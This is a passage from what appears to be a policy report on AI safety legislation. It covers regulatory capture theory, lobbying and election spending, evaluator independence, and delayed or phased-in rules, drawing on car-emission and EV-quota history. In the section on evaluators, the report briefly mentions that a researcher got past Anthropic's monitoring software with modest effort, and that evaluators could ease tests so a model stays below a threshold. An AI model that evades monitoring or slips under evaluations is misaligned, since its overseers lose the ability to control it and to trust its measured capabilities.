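| RAISE: maximum penalties | $10 million, or $30 million for a repeat | $1 million, or $3 million | Looser |
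| June 2026 order: early access | 90 days | Up to 30 days | Looser |
| FRONTIER Act: incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | Tighter |
| FRONTIER Act: revenue test for basic duties | $50 million | None | Tighter |
| FRONTIER Act: "large" developers | $500 million of revenue | $50 million of revenue and $1 billion of AI spending over 36 months | Neutral |
| FRONTIER Act: compliance audit | Every six months | Every year | Looser |
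| FRONTIER Act: six-monthly review of precautions | Revenue above $500 million | Revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over 36 months | Looser |
| FRONTIER Act: emergency orders | None | Up to 45 or 90 days, with penalties of up to $10 million a day | Tighter |

Some of the stricter figures, such as the 24-hour deadline and the lower threshold for catastrophic harm, became law in California and New York, so bargaining does not always weaken the numbers.

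However, most of the stricter changes cost the largest companies little or nothing, such as requiring faster incident reports or covering start-ups without revenue. Lawmakers more often relaxed the expensive requirements, such as audits, high penalties and long reviews. California's committee added a 24-hour deadline and a yearly audit to SB 53 on the same day, and only the deadline became law. The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders are the clearest exception, because stopping a leading model could cost its developer billions of dollars. But the bill has not passed, and Congress could still remove the orders. SB 1047's shutdown requirement was one of its most controversial provisions, and none of the state laws that followed includes it.

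CSIS compared six state bills with European rules, international commitments and a proposal by Anthropic, and found that the modest bills, which resembled existing company practice, became law while the strictest ones failed. This fits SB 1047 and SB 53, but the evidence is limited. SB 1047 passed both houses and failed because one governor vetoed it. Illinois also enacted compulsory outside audits in 2026, after California and New York had both dropped them, so a state can pass a law stricter than the industry prefers.

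The resemblance between laws and company practice could have several causes. Companies may have blocked any provision that would have made them change. Or they may have adopted safety frameworks early because they expected laws to require them. CSIS favours a third explanation, that the same companies, researchers and campaigners advised lawmakers in several places at once and gradually settled on similar ideas. The drafting record partly supports each explanation, so it is hard to tell regulatory capture from ordinary compromise.

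A law that copies current practice still has some value because it stops companies from abandoning their safety measures when competition gets fierce. How much it protects the public depends on how good the practice was. CSIS cites a 2025 review by the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, which found that only three of seven leading companies reported substantial testing for dangers such as bioterrorism. It also cites ratings by SaferAI, a research group, in which the best company scored 34% for risk management.

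## Is the weakening of these numbers regulatory capture?

Nobody has proved that regulatory capture explains the weaker numbers in AI laws. Companies asked for several of the weaker numbers and got them, but to prove capture, a critic would also have to show that the stricter numbers served the public better and that the companies' efforts caused the change. Critics also disagree about what the companies want. Some accuse them of weakening rules to save money, while David Sacks and others accuse the largest developers of seeking rules that would hold back their rivals.

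### The main theories

The economist George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that industries usually acquire regulation for their own benefit. A government can help an industry by giving it cash, keeping out new competitors, hindering substitutes or fixing prices. Stigler thought established companies would generally prefer limits on entry to cash, because cash would attract new companies that would share it.

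An essay in ProMarket (2021) explains that producers tend to win these contests because a small group can organise more easily than millions of consumers. Stigler's example was the American quota on oil imports, which raised the cost of petroleum products by at least $5 billion a year. That was about $25 for each of roughly 200 million people, too little for most of them to campaign about.

Stigler also studied a number that states wrote into law, the maximum weight of a truck. Railways were losing business to trucks in the early 1930s, mainly on short journeys. Texas and Louisiana allowed a truck to carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railway station, but 7,000 pounds if it served two or more and so competed with the trains. Comparing the limits for four-wheel trucks in 48 states, Stigler estimated that

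*W* = 12.28 + 0.0336*F* + 0.0287*H* + 0.2641*R*,

where *W* is the weight limit in thousands of pounds, *F* is the number of farm trucks per 1,000 agricultural workers, *H* is the average length of a rail journey in miles, and *R* is the percentage of roads with a good surface. If two states differed only in that one had rail journeys 100 miles longer, its limit would be about 2,900 pounds higher. Stigler's explanation was that railways with long journeys had less to fear from trucks and so fought them less. But ten more percentage points of good road went with about 2,600 extra pounds, which is what a state would choose if it only wanted to protect its roads.

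In 1976 another economist, Sam Peltzman, described regulators as politicians who balance several groups. In Peltzman's model, a regulator sets a price *p* to win as much political support *M* as possible. Support rises with the industry's profit π and falls as customers pay more. The best price for the regulator satisfies

*M*<sub>π</sub> × π′(*p*) = −*M*<sub>*p*</sub>.

The left side is the support gained from the industry when the price rises slightly, and the right side is the support lost among customers. At the price that maximises profit, π′(*p*) is zero, so a small price cut barely reduces the industry's profit and still pleases customers. A regulator who needs any support from customers will therefore never give the industry everything it wants. Applied to AI, the model predicts that the numbers will be compromises and will get stricter when the public gets angrier. The shorter reporting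 deadline in the FRONTIER Act, which appeared just after the public learned of the Hugging Face break-in, fits that prediction.

*Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2014) objects that scholars often infer capture merely from who benefited. One of its examples is an 1892 letter in which the railway lawyer Richard Olney advised a railway president not to seek the abolition of the Interstate Commerce Commission. Olney expected the commission to come to share the railways' view as it aged. The letter shows only that one lawyer thought the railways could capture their regulator, though scholars have often cited it as evidence that they did.

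### A checklist for capture

Carpenter and Moss define capture as regulation "consistently or repeatedly directed away from the public interest" and towards the industry's, "by the intent and action of the industry itself", according to The New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?* This gives a critic four things to establish:

1. **Public interest:** what a rule that served the public would have required.
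2. **Shift:** that the rule moved away from this and towards what the industry wanted, and that such moves happened repeatedly.
3. **Intent:** that the industry wanted the shift.
4. **Action:** that the industry did something to bring it about, and that this caused the change.

The public interest is the hardest to establish. In ProMarket, Carpenter suggests using the purpose Congress wrote into a statute as the standard. That works for an agency applying an existing law, but helps little while legislators are still deciding what the law should say.

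In *The Complexity of Regulatory Capture*, the law professor Shapiro (2012) proposes an easier test, under which an agency is presumed captured if it consistently adopts the safety policies that companies propose. A critic could meet this test with public documents alone. But the same presumption would apply to an agency that agreed with companies because they were right.

### What researchers have found

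For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues held 17 interviews with AI policy experts in January and February 2024. They chose people from government, universities, think tanks and advocacy groups, and excluded anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose AI. Each interviewee saw a table of ways companies might influence policy and picked the ones they thought mattered most in AI.

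| Channel of influence | Interviews naming it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the agenda | 15 | Offering a company's own safety policy as a model for regulation |
| Advocacy | 13 | Private meetings and dinners with officials |
| Influence over academics | 10 | Funding university laboratories |
| Managing information | 9 | Withholding details of training data |
| Status | 7 | Politicians wanting to be close to famous executives |

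Most of the experts worried about weak rules or none at all, and one described attempts to raise the compute threshold in the EU AI Act. Only three discussed companies using regulation against competitors. One of those three doubted that AI developers wanted to do this yet, because they weren't making money from their products. That reason is weaker now that the largest developers have billions of dollars in revenue.

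Most interviewees also did not think companies had captured American AI policy. The study reports what well-placed people believed before any of the state laws on frontier AI had passed, so it is better evidence of how companies try to influence policy than of whether they succeed.

*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) looked for 27 mechanisms of capture in 100 news articles and found 249 instances. The choice of articles strongly affected the results. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the 25 articles from the researchers' own collection, but in only 3% of the 75 Reuters articles they found through a systematic search. Two people read each article. They initially chose exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 of the 100, and settled their differences by discussion. The list of mechanisms is broad enough to include promoting AI's abilities without evidence, and the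 researchers say they did not try to measure how much capture occurs.

A third study, *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026), found little support for the idea that public comments alone let companies capture the regulatory process. When US agencies consider new rules, anyone can send them written comments, and a company could in theory overwhelm officials with technical material. The study examined 2,664 substantial comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. Among comments of the same length, those from businesses cited less evidence than others, while those from universities, governments and civil society groups cited significantly more research and law. The data did not include what companies told officials in private.

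### Lobbying and the 2026 midterms

From July to September 2026, Nvidia reported spending $2.15 million on federal lobbying, Anthropic $2.11 million and OpenAI $1.53 million, a record for each, according to Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026). Nvidia calculated its total under a different legal definition, so the figures are not strictly comparable. In the first quarter, six large technology and AI companies together had 307 lobbyists, more than one for every two members of Congress (Fortune, 2026).

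OpenAI's lobbying filing covered evaluations of frontier models and safety oversight, according to UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia set US lobbying spending records* (2026). But the filings don't show whether a company asked for a higher number or a lower one. Anthropic, which has supported several AI safety laws, spent more on lobbying than OpenAI.

At the end of the record quarter, the companies signed a voluntary safety agreement at a White House ceremony. The agreement was 308 words long and lacked the specific testing guidelines in the commitments companies made under President Biden, according to a former government adviser quoted by the news agency AP. The companies may not have needed lobbying to get these terms, because the Trump administration had opposed most AI regulation since its first day in office.

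Two networks of political groups with opposing aims also spent heavily on the midterm elections. The spending and results in the table come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light federal regulation | Stricter oversight |
| Backers include | Investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz; OpenAI president Greg Brockman | Anthropic |
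| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates elected to Congress | 41 of 48, with two races not yet called | 10 of 17 |
| Primary campaign of Alex Bores | $8 million against | $15 million in support |

Anthropic provided half of the $80 million that Public First Action had raised, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*.

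Leading the Future's higher success rate is weak evidence of its power, because it backed many candidates in safe seats. Its best-known victory was the defeat of Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act. The group announced its campaign against him in November 2025, while the bill awaited Governor Hochul's signature (Lau, Tolentino and Lennett, 2025, *November 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Hochul signed the bill the next month after legislators agreed to weaken it. The campaign may have made politicians more cautious, but California's law had already given New York a milder model to copy.

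The Bores campaign also caused problems for the industry. Many OpenAI employees objected, and Brockman withdrew a planned donation of $25 million. Scott Wiener, who wrote California's SB 53, won a seat in Congress with Public First's help. In Florida, Leading the Future spent more than $2 million supporting Byron Donalds for governor, but he then backed state AI rules that its donors opposed.

Money is probably more useful for stopping a bill than for passing one. A federal bill needs both chambers and usually the president, so an opponent has several chances to block it or demand concessions. Leading the Future could therefore lose many of the elections it spends on and still get a bill's numerical requirements weakened.

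### Are companies avoiding costs or burdening rivals?

Sacks has accused Anthropic of capture since at least October 2025, when he was the White House's AI chief. He called its support for regulation a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" that was harming start-ups, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark replied that simple rules with thresholds could protect start-ups.

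In a September 2026 post, reproduced in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026), Sacks added that Anthropic and OpenAI could slow down without anyone's permission. He told them to stop seeking evaluators to "police competitors who aren't even at the frontier". Dario Amodei wants a law mainly because a company that slows down alone may lose ground to its rivals.

Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a conservative blog post, outlines and attacks Amodei's November plan. According to the post, the plan would require risk assessments before a developer trained a new frontier model or used it internally, and would let the government block training it considered too dangerous. Axios reported in December that Sacks had called this plan regulatory capture too. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* had similarly argued that only rich, established companies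 could meet the requirements Amodei proposed in September.

OpenAI faced the same criticism in September when it asked Congress for mandatory testing, incident reporting and safety checks before release. The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* objects that well-resourced developers already do everything on OpenAI's list, while a smaller company would have to build a department to comply.

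Rules can hurt small companies even when nobody intends it. Peltzman has pointed out that large drug companies can bear the cost of proving a drug safe more easily than small ones, and that the costs of the 2010 Dodd-Frank banking reforms led many smaller banks to close or sell (Conversable Economist, 2022).

The accusations lead to different predictions about how the numbers in AI laws should change.

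| | If companies want to avoid costs | If large developers want to burden rivals | What has happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage thresholds | They rise | They fall until they cover smaller rivals | State laws reserved more duties for large developers; the FRONTIER Act's lowest tier was extended to start-ups without revenue |
| Duties of large developers | They shrink | They stay, if small companies must meet them too | California and New York dropped audits from their bills; Illinois required them |
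| Penalties | They shrink | They stay at levels that only large companies can afford | New York cut its maximum by 90% |

The record, particularly the loss of audits and the smaller penalties, fits cost avoidance better. The higher revenue thresholds are harder to explain this way, because the largest developers earn far more than $500 million and saved nothing when California and New York adopted that figure. The change mainly helped smaller companies, the opposite of what a large developer would want if it were trying to burden its rivals.

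A revenue threshold also limits the burden of a fixed cost on small companies. If the full duties cost $5 million a year, a company with $50 million in revenue would spend 10% of it on them. With a threshold of $500 million, no company subject to the duties would spend more than 1% of its revenue on them.

Anthropic's draft bill fits Sacks's theory in one respect, because it would lower the compute threshold to 10^25 operations. But its financial test means it could burden only fairly large rivals, not start-ups.

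Amodei's proposed waiting period could protect a leading company in a way that has little to do with the cost of compliance. Suppose the leader takes six months to develop each new model, and a rival that is six months behind takes four. The rival gains two months with each model and catches up after three models, or 12 months. If both had to wait three months before using a new model to develop the next, the rival would still need three models, but they would take 21 months, so the leader would stay ahead nine months longer. The wait would also help a rival slower than the leader, because that rival would fall behind less quickly.

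A former congressional staffer in Wei and colleagues' study suggested that a large company may want the law to require what it already does, so that it avoids new costs while its competitors have to catch up. This motive combines the two accusations. It fits OpenAI, which opposed SB 1047 and later asked for federal rules close to its existing practice. It fits Anthropic less well, because Amodei recommends waits of 60 to 90 days, much longer than the company's own 14 days.

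### Testing one change

The White House's decision to shorten its planned review of new models from 90 days to 30 is a good test of the checklist, because WIRED and other outlets reported in detail how it happened.

| Step | Evidence | Can a critic show it? |
|---|---|---|
| Public interest | No law says how long a review should last. Thirty days is enough for many tests, but METR's study of Anthropic took 11 weeks | No |
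| Shift | Officials moved 60 days towards what companies wanted | Yes, but only once, and not that it harmed the public |
| Intent | Industry leaders reportedly wanted 14 days | Largely |
| Action | AI companies and Sacks warned that 90 days was too long. Trump cancelled the signing, then approved 30 days after deciding that enough of the industry would accept it | Yes, and it probably caused the change |

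The evidence of influence is strong, but a critic would still need to show what the public lost, perhaps by finding dangers that testers typically discover between days 31 and 90. Even then, one changed number would not meet Carpenter and Moss's requirement that such shifts happen repeatedly. Of the 16 changes to American bills, laws and orders compared earlier, nine loosened a measure, five tightened it and two were neutral. This pattern favours the industry, but nobody has shown that the public was worse off in each of the nine cases.

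### Evaluators who depend on developers

A company may be able to weaken a mandate without changing its text if it has influence over the testers. An evaluator that wants to keep a developer's goodwill could choose a smaller token budget or an easier set of tasks, so that a model falls below a capability threshold.

Anthropic has hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years, according to The American Conservative. That is $200 million a year, about 13 times the annual budget of the federal government's AI testing centre. Graham Steele, a former Treasury official, told AP that evaluators hired by companies can be vulnerable to undue pressure.

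METR takes no payment from developers but depends on them for access. Sacks says METR is "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff". The American Conservative reports that Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker, has partly funded METR. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei.

These ties are a good reason to want other evaluators as well, but they don't show that METR has softened its findings. It has published unwelcome ones, including that its researcher could get past Anthropic's monitoring software with modest effort. This kind of influence also doesn't fit the definition of capture well, because evaluators who share a company's assumptions may judge it leniently without the company intending it. Wei and colleagues call this problem cultural capture.

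Replacing these evaluators would take time. The advocacy group ARI argues in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* that no independent market for checking AI developers exists yet, so the government should do the work first and gradually hand it over to private organisations it has approved.

### Ordinary reasons for changing a number

Regulators need information that only companies have. An official who has never seen a frontier training run cannot easily judge whether an audit would take two weeks or two months. For this reason, Wei and colleagues consider some industry involvement inevitable and desirable. The risk is that companies choose which facts to share. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that capture is especially likely in fields like AI, where technology changes quickly, a few companies hold most of the resources, and regulators know much less than the companies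 do.

Early numbers are also often wrong. The threshold of 10^26 operations looked reasonable in 2023 but now misses some leading models. Anthropic published the evidence for this, so in that case a company's information supported a stricter number. But the July text of the FRONTIER Act would let officials correct the bill's thresholds by raising them, not by lowering them.

Sponsors may also weaken a bill to get enough votes. According to Wiblin, Democrats will have at least 250 House seats and 56 Senate seats in the next Congress. Even if they all supported an AI bill, it would need four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes that most bills require. Overriding a presidential veto would take 11 Republican senators and up to 40 Republican representatives. Wiblin thinks winning that many votes could mean watering down the rules until they were not especially useful. A sponsor who gave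 up annual audits to win those votes would please the companies, even if none of them had asked for it.

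## What do phase-ins and grace periods do to a mandate?

Delaying the start of a rule gives companies time to comply and opponents time to get rid of it. American carmakers missed the emission deadlines that Congress set in 1970, yet by 1975 most new cars had catalytic converters. A national staffing minimum for American nursing homes, issued in 2024, was eliminated before its main requirements took effect. Governments have already begun delaying AI rules. In July 2026 the European Union postponed part of its AI Act by up to 16 months, and Colorado has twice delayed the start of its AI law and has also rewritten it.

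### Why rules start late

A grace period suspends the penalty for breaking a duty but leaves the duty in place, whereas a phase-in delays or staggers the duty itself.

Lawmakers often delay a rule because something it depends on doesn't exist yet. Illinois will not require audits of AI developers until 2028, which gives auditors time to learn the work. If audits were due next month, developers would bid against each other for the few qualified firms and get hurried work. A delay also makes compliance cheaper, since building a requirement into the next product usually costs less than altering a finished one. Officials can also learn from the early stages. The July U.S. House text of the FRONTIER Act, for example, would have Congress's audit office report every year on whether there were enough independent verifiers.

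The danger of a phase-in or grace period is that a rule is easiest to repeal before anyone has obeyed it. Suppose a rule costs a company $40 million to prepare for and $5 million a year to follow. Once the company has prepared, repeal saves it only the $5 million a year, and it may even want to keep the rule so that newcomers have to pay the $40 million too. Supporters of a rule that hasn't started also can't point to any harm it has prevented. If the delay is long enough, an election may replace the officials who wrote the rule.

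### Regulatory hold-up

Gersbach and Glazer (1999) note in *Markets and regulatory hold-up problems* that many environmental rules work only if companies first make investments they cannot undo. A company may engage in regulatory hold-up, declining to invest in order to force the regulator to drop the rule.

In an invented example, ten companies face a new rule. Preparing costs each of them $40 million, and a company that is unprepared when the government enforces the rule loses $100 million. Enforcement also costs the public $30 million for each unprepared company, through lost services and jobs. Upholding the rule is worth $130 million to the public in total. The government will therefore enforce the rule if four companies are unprepared, which costs the public $120 million, but not if five are, which would cost $150 million.

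Each company's best choice depends on what it expects the other nine to do.

| Other companies unprepared | Cost if this company prepares | Cost if it does not | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 3 | $40 million | $100 million, because the government enforces | Prepare |
| 4 | $40 million | Nothing, because the government relents | Do not prepare |
| 5 to 9 | $40 million, wasted | Nothing, because the government relents | Do not prepare |

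The companies will all prepare if each expects the others to, but if each expects the others to hold out, none will prepare and the government will give up. They prefer the second outcome, which saves them $40 million each, and they can reach it without a secret agreement. Raising the penalty from $100 million to $1 billion would change nothing in the last two rows, because the government would never impose it. Gersbach and Glazer similarly find that a tax on emissions may not solve the problem when it is the government's only tool.

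One company that complies can make enforcement worthwhile. Its customers keep their service, and customers of the other nine can switch to it, so enforcement does less damage. If the public cost fell from $30 million to $12 million per unprepared company, enforcing the rule against all nine would cost $108 million, less than the $130 million it is worth. The company that prepared would also win business from its rivals. If that business brought in more than $40 million of profit, being the only one to comply would be profitable, and the others would then have to follow. This works only if the company that complies has room for the extra customers, which an AI developer short of chips might not.

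A government can also pay companies to go first. Gersbach and Glazer show that tradeable permits can overcome hold-up, even if companies never trade them. This is probably because a company that invests when others don't will have spare permits that the others need to buy. Breitscheidel and Gersbach (2005), in *Self-Financing Environmental Mechanisms*, study schemes that tax some companies to subsidise others, and find that announcing the subsidy in advance seems to work better than announcing the tax. In the invented example, the government could promise $45 million to every company that prepares and collect the money from those that don't. If one company prepared, the other nine would pay $5 million each. If five prepared, the other five would pay $45 million each. The first company to prepare would come out ahead, and waiting would become more expensive with each company that followed.

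Frontier AI has only a handful of developers, which makes it easier for them to hold out together. But an audit costs a large developer very little compared with its revenue, so the developer has less reason to gamble on the government giving up. The risk of developers holding out would be greater with a spending floor, because a developer that had to move $400 million into safety research, as in the earlier example of a 10% floor, could truthfully say at the deadline that it hadn't had time to hire the researchers.

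### Europe's postponement

The EU AI Act entered into force on August 1, 2024, and its duties were to start in stages over the next three years. In July 2026 the EU changed some of those dates through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI.

| Duty | Original start | Current start |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on certain uses of AI | February 2, 2025 | Unchanged, but with new bans from December 2, 2026 |
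| Duties for general-purpose models | August 2, 2025 | Unchanged |
| Machine-readable marking of AI-generated content, for systems already on sale | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2026 |
| High-risk systems used in areas such as hiring and credit | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
| High-risk systems built into regulated products | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |

The new bans cover AI systems for making child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. The postponement never included the 10^25 threshold for the most powerful models. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*, a law firm's summary, confirms that the duties for general-purpose models still apply.

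The EU's stated reason for the delay is that the technical standards and the national authorities that would enforce the rules were both late, which made compliance more expensive than expected. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) explains that a company that follows the standards will be presumed to comply with the Act. Without them, each company would have to guess what the Act's general requirements meant for its product. Industry experts help write such standards, so companies could in principle cause a delay and then benefit from it, but the regulation contains no evidence that they did.

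The rules for general-purpose models also had a grace period. The duties began in August 2025, but the European Commission could not fine developers for breaking them until August 2026. That date was not postponed, probably in part because the Code of Practice came out just before the duties began and gave developers a detailed guide to compliance, which the high-risk rules lacked.

The Commission first proposed a flexible start for the high-risk rules. According to CMS's *Digital omnibus on AI*, the rules would have applied six or 12 months after the Commission confirmed that standards or other guidance were available, with December 2027 and August 2028 as the latest possible dates. The final law made those latest dates fixed. Under the original proposal, if the Commission had confirmed on January 1, 2027 that guidance for hiring systems was available, the rules for those systems would have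 started that July, five months earlier than they now will. Companies can plan more easily around a fixed date, but the rules will no longer start sooner if the standards are ready early.

The postponement also rewarded companies that had not prepared. The new law took effect on July 27, 2026, six days before the main high-risk duties were due to begin. A company that had spent two years getting ready could have waited without penalty, so its managers may put off preparing for the next deadline.

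Under the European Union regulation, a company that has sold even one unit of a high-risk system before the rules start can keep selling the same model without meeting them, as long as it does not significantly change the design. The 16-month delay therefore gives companies more time to release systems that may never have to comply. Frequent updates will eventually bring many of these systems under the rules, and those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.

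### South Korea and Colorado

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on January 22, 2026, but the government said it would not impose fines for at least a year. The National Assembly passed the law in December 2024, so companies will have more than two years' notice before any fine. The grace period makes little difference to a large developer because the maximum fine is small. It may matter more to small companies, and it lets officials spend the first year explaining the law.

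Colorado's 2024 AI law, SB 24-205, required companies to assess the impact of AI systems used in important decisions, such as hiring and lending, and to guard against discrimination. Governor Jared Polis and AI companies soon complained that it went too far, according to Mondaq's *What To Know About Colorado’s Repeal And Replacement*. The law was due to take effect on February 1, 2026. In 2025 legislators failed to agree on how to change it and postponed it to June 30, 2026, according to Mondaq's *Colorado AI Law In Flux* (2026).

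The extra five months gave opponents time to challenge the law. Elon Musk's xAI sued on April 9, 2026, and the US Justice Department joined the case two weeks later. On April 27 a judge approved an agreement that the state's attorney general would not enforce the law until 14 days after a ruling on xAI's request to block it. xAI could wait to make that request until Colorado had finished writing its detailed rules. On May 14 Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189, which takes effect on January 1, 2027. Robert Rodriguez, who sponsored both laws, said of the first, "I was maybe a little bit ahead of my time," according to CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026).

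The replacement drops the impact assessments and focuses on telling people when a system has influenced a decision about them. A company that turns someone down must explain the system's role within 30 days, and in some cases the person can ask for a human review. National Law Review's *Colorado Rewrites Its AI Law Before It Takes Effect* (2026) notes that the new law also gives some violators 60 days to fix a problem before the state can act. The law is stricter in one respect, since it no longer exempts small businesses, according to National Law Review's *Colorado’s SB 26-189* (2026). Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that the privacy group EPIC said the new law removes "many important safety and testing requirements".

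The opponents used the time to sue and to negotiate a weaker law, so nobody had to find out whether companies were ready. This was not hold-up in Gersbach and Glazer's sense. No court ever ruled that the first law was invalid.

Enforcement could be delayed again. The attorney general scheduled a hearing on rules for the replacement law for October 26 (Mills, 2026, *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*). The April agreement may also cover this law. If it does, and the state finishes the rules on December 31, xAI files its request 28 days later and the court takes three months to decide, the state could not enforce the law until about the middle of May 2027, more than 15 months after the original start date.

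### The delays in the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act has several waiting periods. If Congress passed the July text and the president signed it on March 1, 2027, the main dates would be as follows.

| Event | Deadline in the bill | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency orders available | None stated | March 1, 2027 |
| Commerce Department issues rules on safety frameworks and verifiers | 180 days | August 28, 2027 |
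| Large developers publish a framework, hire an auditor and register | One year | March 1, 2028 |
| Very large developers hire a licensed verifier | One year after the first verifier gets a licence | March 1, 2029, if the first licence comes on March 1, 2028 |
| First verifier's report | Within six months | September 1, 2029 |

The first report under the most demanding duty could therefore take 30 months. The duty has no fixed start date, since it begins only when the department licenses a verifier with room for a client. If the department were slow or found no suitable applicant, very large developers would not have to hire one. A hostile administration could suspend this part of the law without amending it.

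Companies that grow into the upper tiers later would get much less time. A developer that first qualified as large in 2030 would have 90 days to publish a framework and hire an auditor. That is reasonable, because auditors should exist by then and the developer could anticipate crossing the threshold.

The bill's ban on state rules has no waiting period. Rep. Trahan's office has said the bill would federalise the frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). If the ban took effect on signing, California could lose the power to enforce its safety framework requirement in March 2027, a year before the federal one began. A court might avoid that result, because the ban covers "new substantive obligations" and California's are already in force. Trahan's November revision, which spares stronger state laws, would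 probably prevent that gap in enforcement.

### Delays and model generations

Delays of this length are ordinary in most industries, but AI developers release new models often. The table compares each delay with Anthropic's recent 48-day interval between releases. Many releases are improved versions of an existing model, so the table also uses a slower pace of one new generation every six months.

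| Delay | Length | Releases at 48-day intervals | Six-month generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, department's rules | 180 days | 3 | 1 |
| FRONTIER Act, frameworks and audits | 1 year | 7 | 2 |
| FRONTIER Act, first verifier's report in the example | 30 months | 19 | 5 |
| EU, extra time for hiring and credit systems | 16 months | 10 | 2 |
| Colorado, total delay to the start date | 11 months | 6 | 1 |
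| South Korea, no fines | At least 1 year | 7 | 2 |

The table counts only whole intervals. Delay matters most for the FRONTIER Act, which is meant to catch dangers in the newest models. By the time a verifier first reported, the developer might have released five successors to the model that worried Congress. The European and Colorado delays matter less because they concern uses of AI, such as screening job applicants. A hiring system can discriminate whichever model it runs on, so a rule written for an older model would still make sense for a newer one.

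A compute threshold can also go out of date during a long phase-in, before the duties start. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimated, then 30 months after signing a developer could match a model trained at the threshold with about 1% of the compute.

### American car emissions after 1970

In the Clean Air Act Amendments of 1970, Congress ordered carmakers to cut emissions of carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons (unburned fuel) by 90% in 1975 models, and nitrogen oxides by 90% in 1976 models. No carmaker had a proven way to do this in mass production. Congress chose the figures mainly to protect public health and expected the industry to invent the technology to meet them.

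Congress had some reason to doubt the industry's account of what was possible. California had planned to require exhaust controls once it had approved at least two devices, and carmakers said they would not be ready before the 1967 models. In June 1964 the state approved four devices made by outside suppliers, so the carmakers could no longer put off the requirement by waiting. Within about two months they announced that they could fit their own devices to 1966 models. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the manufacturers of conspiring to hold back pollution controls, and they settled without admitting it.

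The 1970 law let the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) postpone the limits by one year if the technology was unavailable and the company had tried in good faith to meet them. The EPA refused to do so in 1972. The next year a federal appeals court told it to reconsider, partly because shutting down a major carmaker would do so much economic damage. The government relents in the hold-up game for the same reason. The EPA then granted the one-year delay but imposed interim limits for 1975.

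| Pollutant | Original limit, in grams per mile | Original model year | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrocarbons | 0.41 | 1975 | Interim limit of 1.5 in 1975; full limit in 1980 |
| Carbon monoxide | 3.4 | 1975 | Interim limit of 15 in 1975; full limit in 1981, with some waivers |
| Nitrogen oxides | 0.4 | 1976 | Congress relaxed the limit to 1.0 for 1981; a limit of 0.4 arrived from 1994 |

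The interim limits still required cuts of about 63% in hydrocarbons and 56% in carbon monoxide from the baseline levels implied by the original 90% target. Most carmakers met them by fitting catalytic converters, which turn pollutants in the exhaust into less harmful gases. Honda met the original 1975 limits without a converter by redesigning the engine. When American manufacturers doubted that this would work in larger cars, Honda modified a Chevrolet Impala, which also met the limits.

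Honda's compliance did not prevent further delays, because the company was too small to replace Detroit's output and enforcing the limits would still have closed American factories. In August 1977, as carmakers prepared to build 1978 models that would have broken the law, Congress postponed the limits again. But converters were standard equipment by then. Carmakers had already bought much of the technology they needed to meet the limits, so they had less to gain from abolishing the law.

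### California's electric car quota

In 1990 California required its largest carmakers to make sure that 2% of the new cars they sold in the state in 1998 produced no exhaust emissions, rising to 10% in 2003. A carmaker selling 200,000 cars a year there would have had to sell 4,000 electric cars in 1998 and 20,000 in 2003.

Regulators weakened the mandate in stages. In 1996, after experts advised that better batteries would not be ready in time, they cancelled the requirements for 1998 to 2002 in return for a much smaller number of demonstration cars. Later changes let carmakers meet most of the 10% with hybrids and very clean petrol cars. General Motors and other manufacturers sued, and in 2002 a federal judge blocked the rule for the next two model years. The state rewrote the rule again in 2003. General Motors took back its EV1 electric cars and crushed most of them.

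However, California kept the programme, which eventually helped a company that wanted the rule to succeed. A carmaker that sold more electric cars than required could sell its surplus credits to others, and Tesla always had a surplus because it made only electric cars. In the first quarter of 2013, Tesla took in about $68 million from selling these credits and reported its first quarterly profit, of about $11 million. Unprepared carmakers were paying a prepared rival, much as in the permit scheme that Gersbach and Glazer studied.

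Plug-in cars, including hybrids that can also burn petrol, passed 10% of California's new car sales in 2021, 18 years after the original deadline. By 2024 they had reached about 25%. The quota was only partly responsible for this growth, because batteries also became much cheaper, buyers received subsidies and other countries were promoting electric cars. In 2022 California set a new schedule, rising from 35% of 2026 models to 100% of 2035 models. Congress and President Trump revoked the federal permission for it in June 2025, and California sued.

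The original quota was based on a bad forecast, since no carmaker could have profitably sold 20,000 battery cars a year in California in 2003, and the state was right to postpone it. The state could later raise the requirement because it had kept the programme, its staff and the credit system.

### The nursing-home staffing rule

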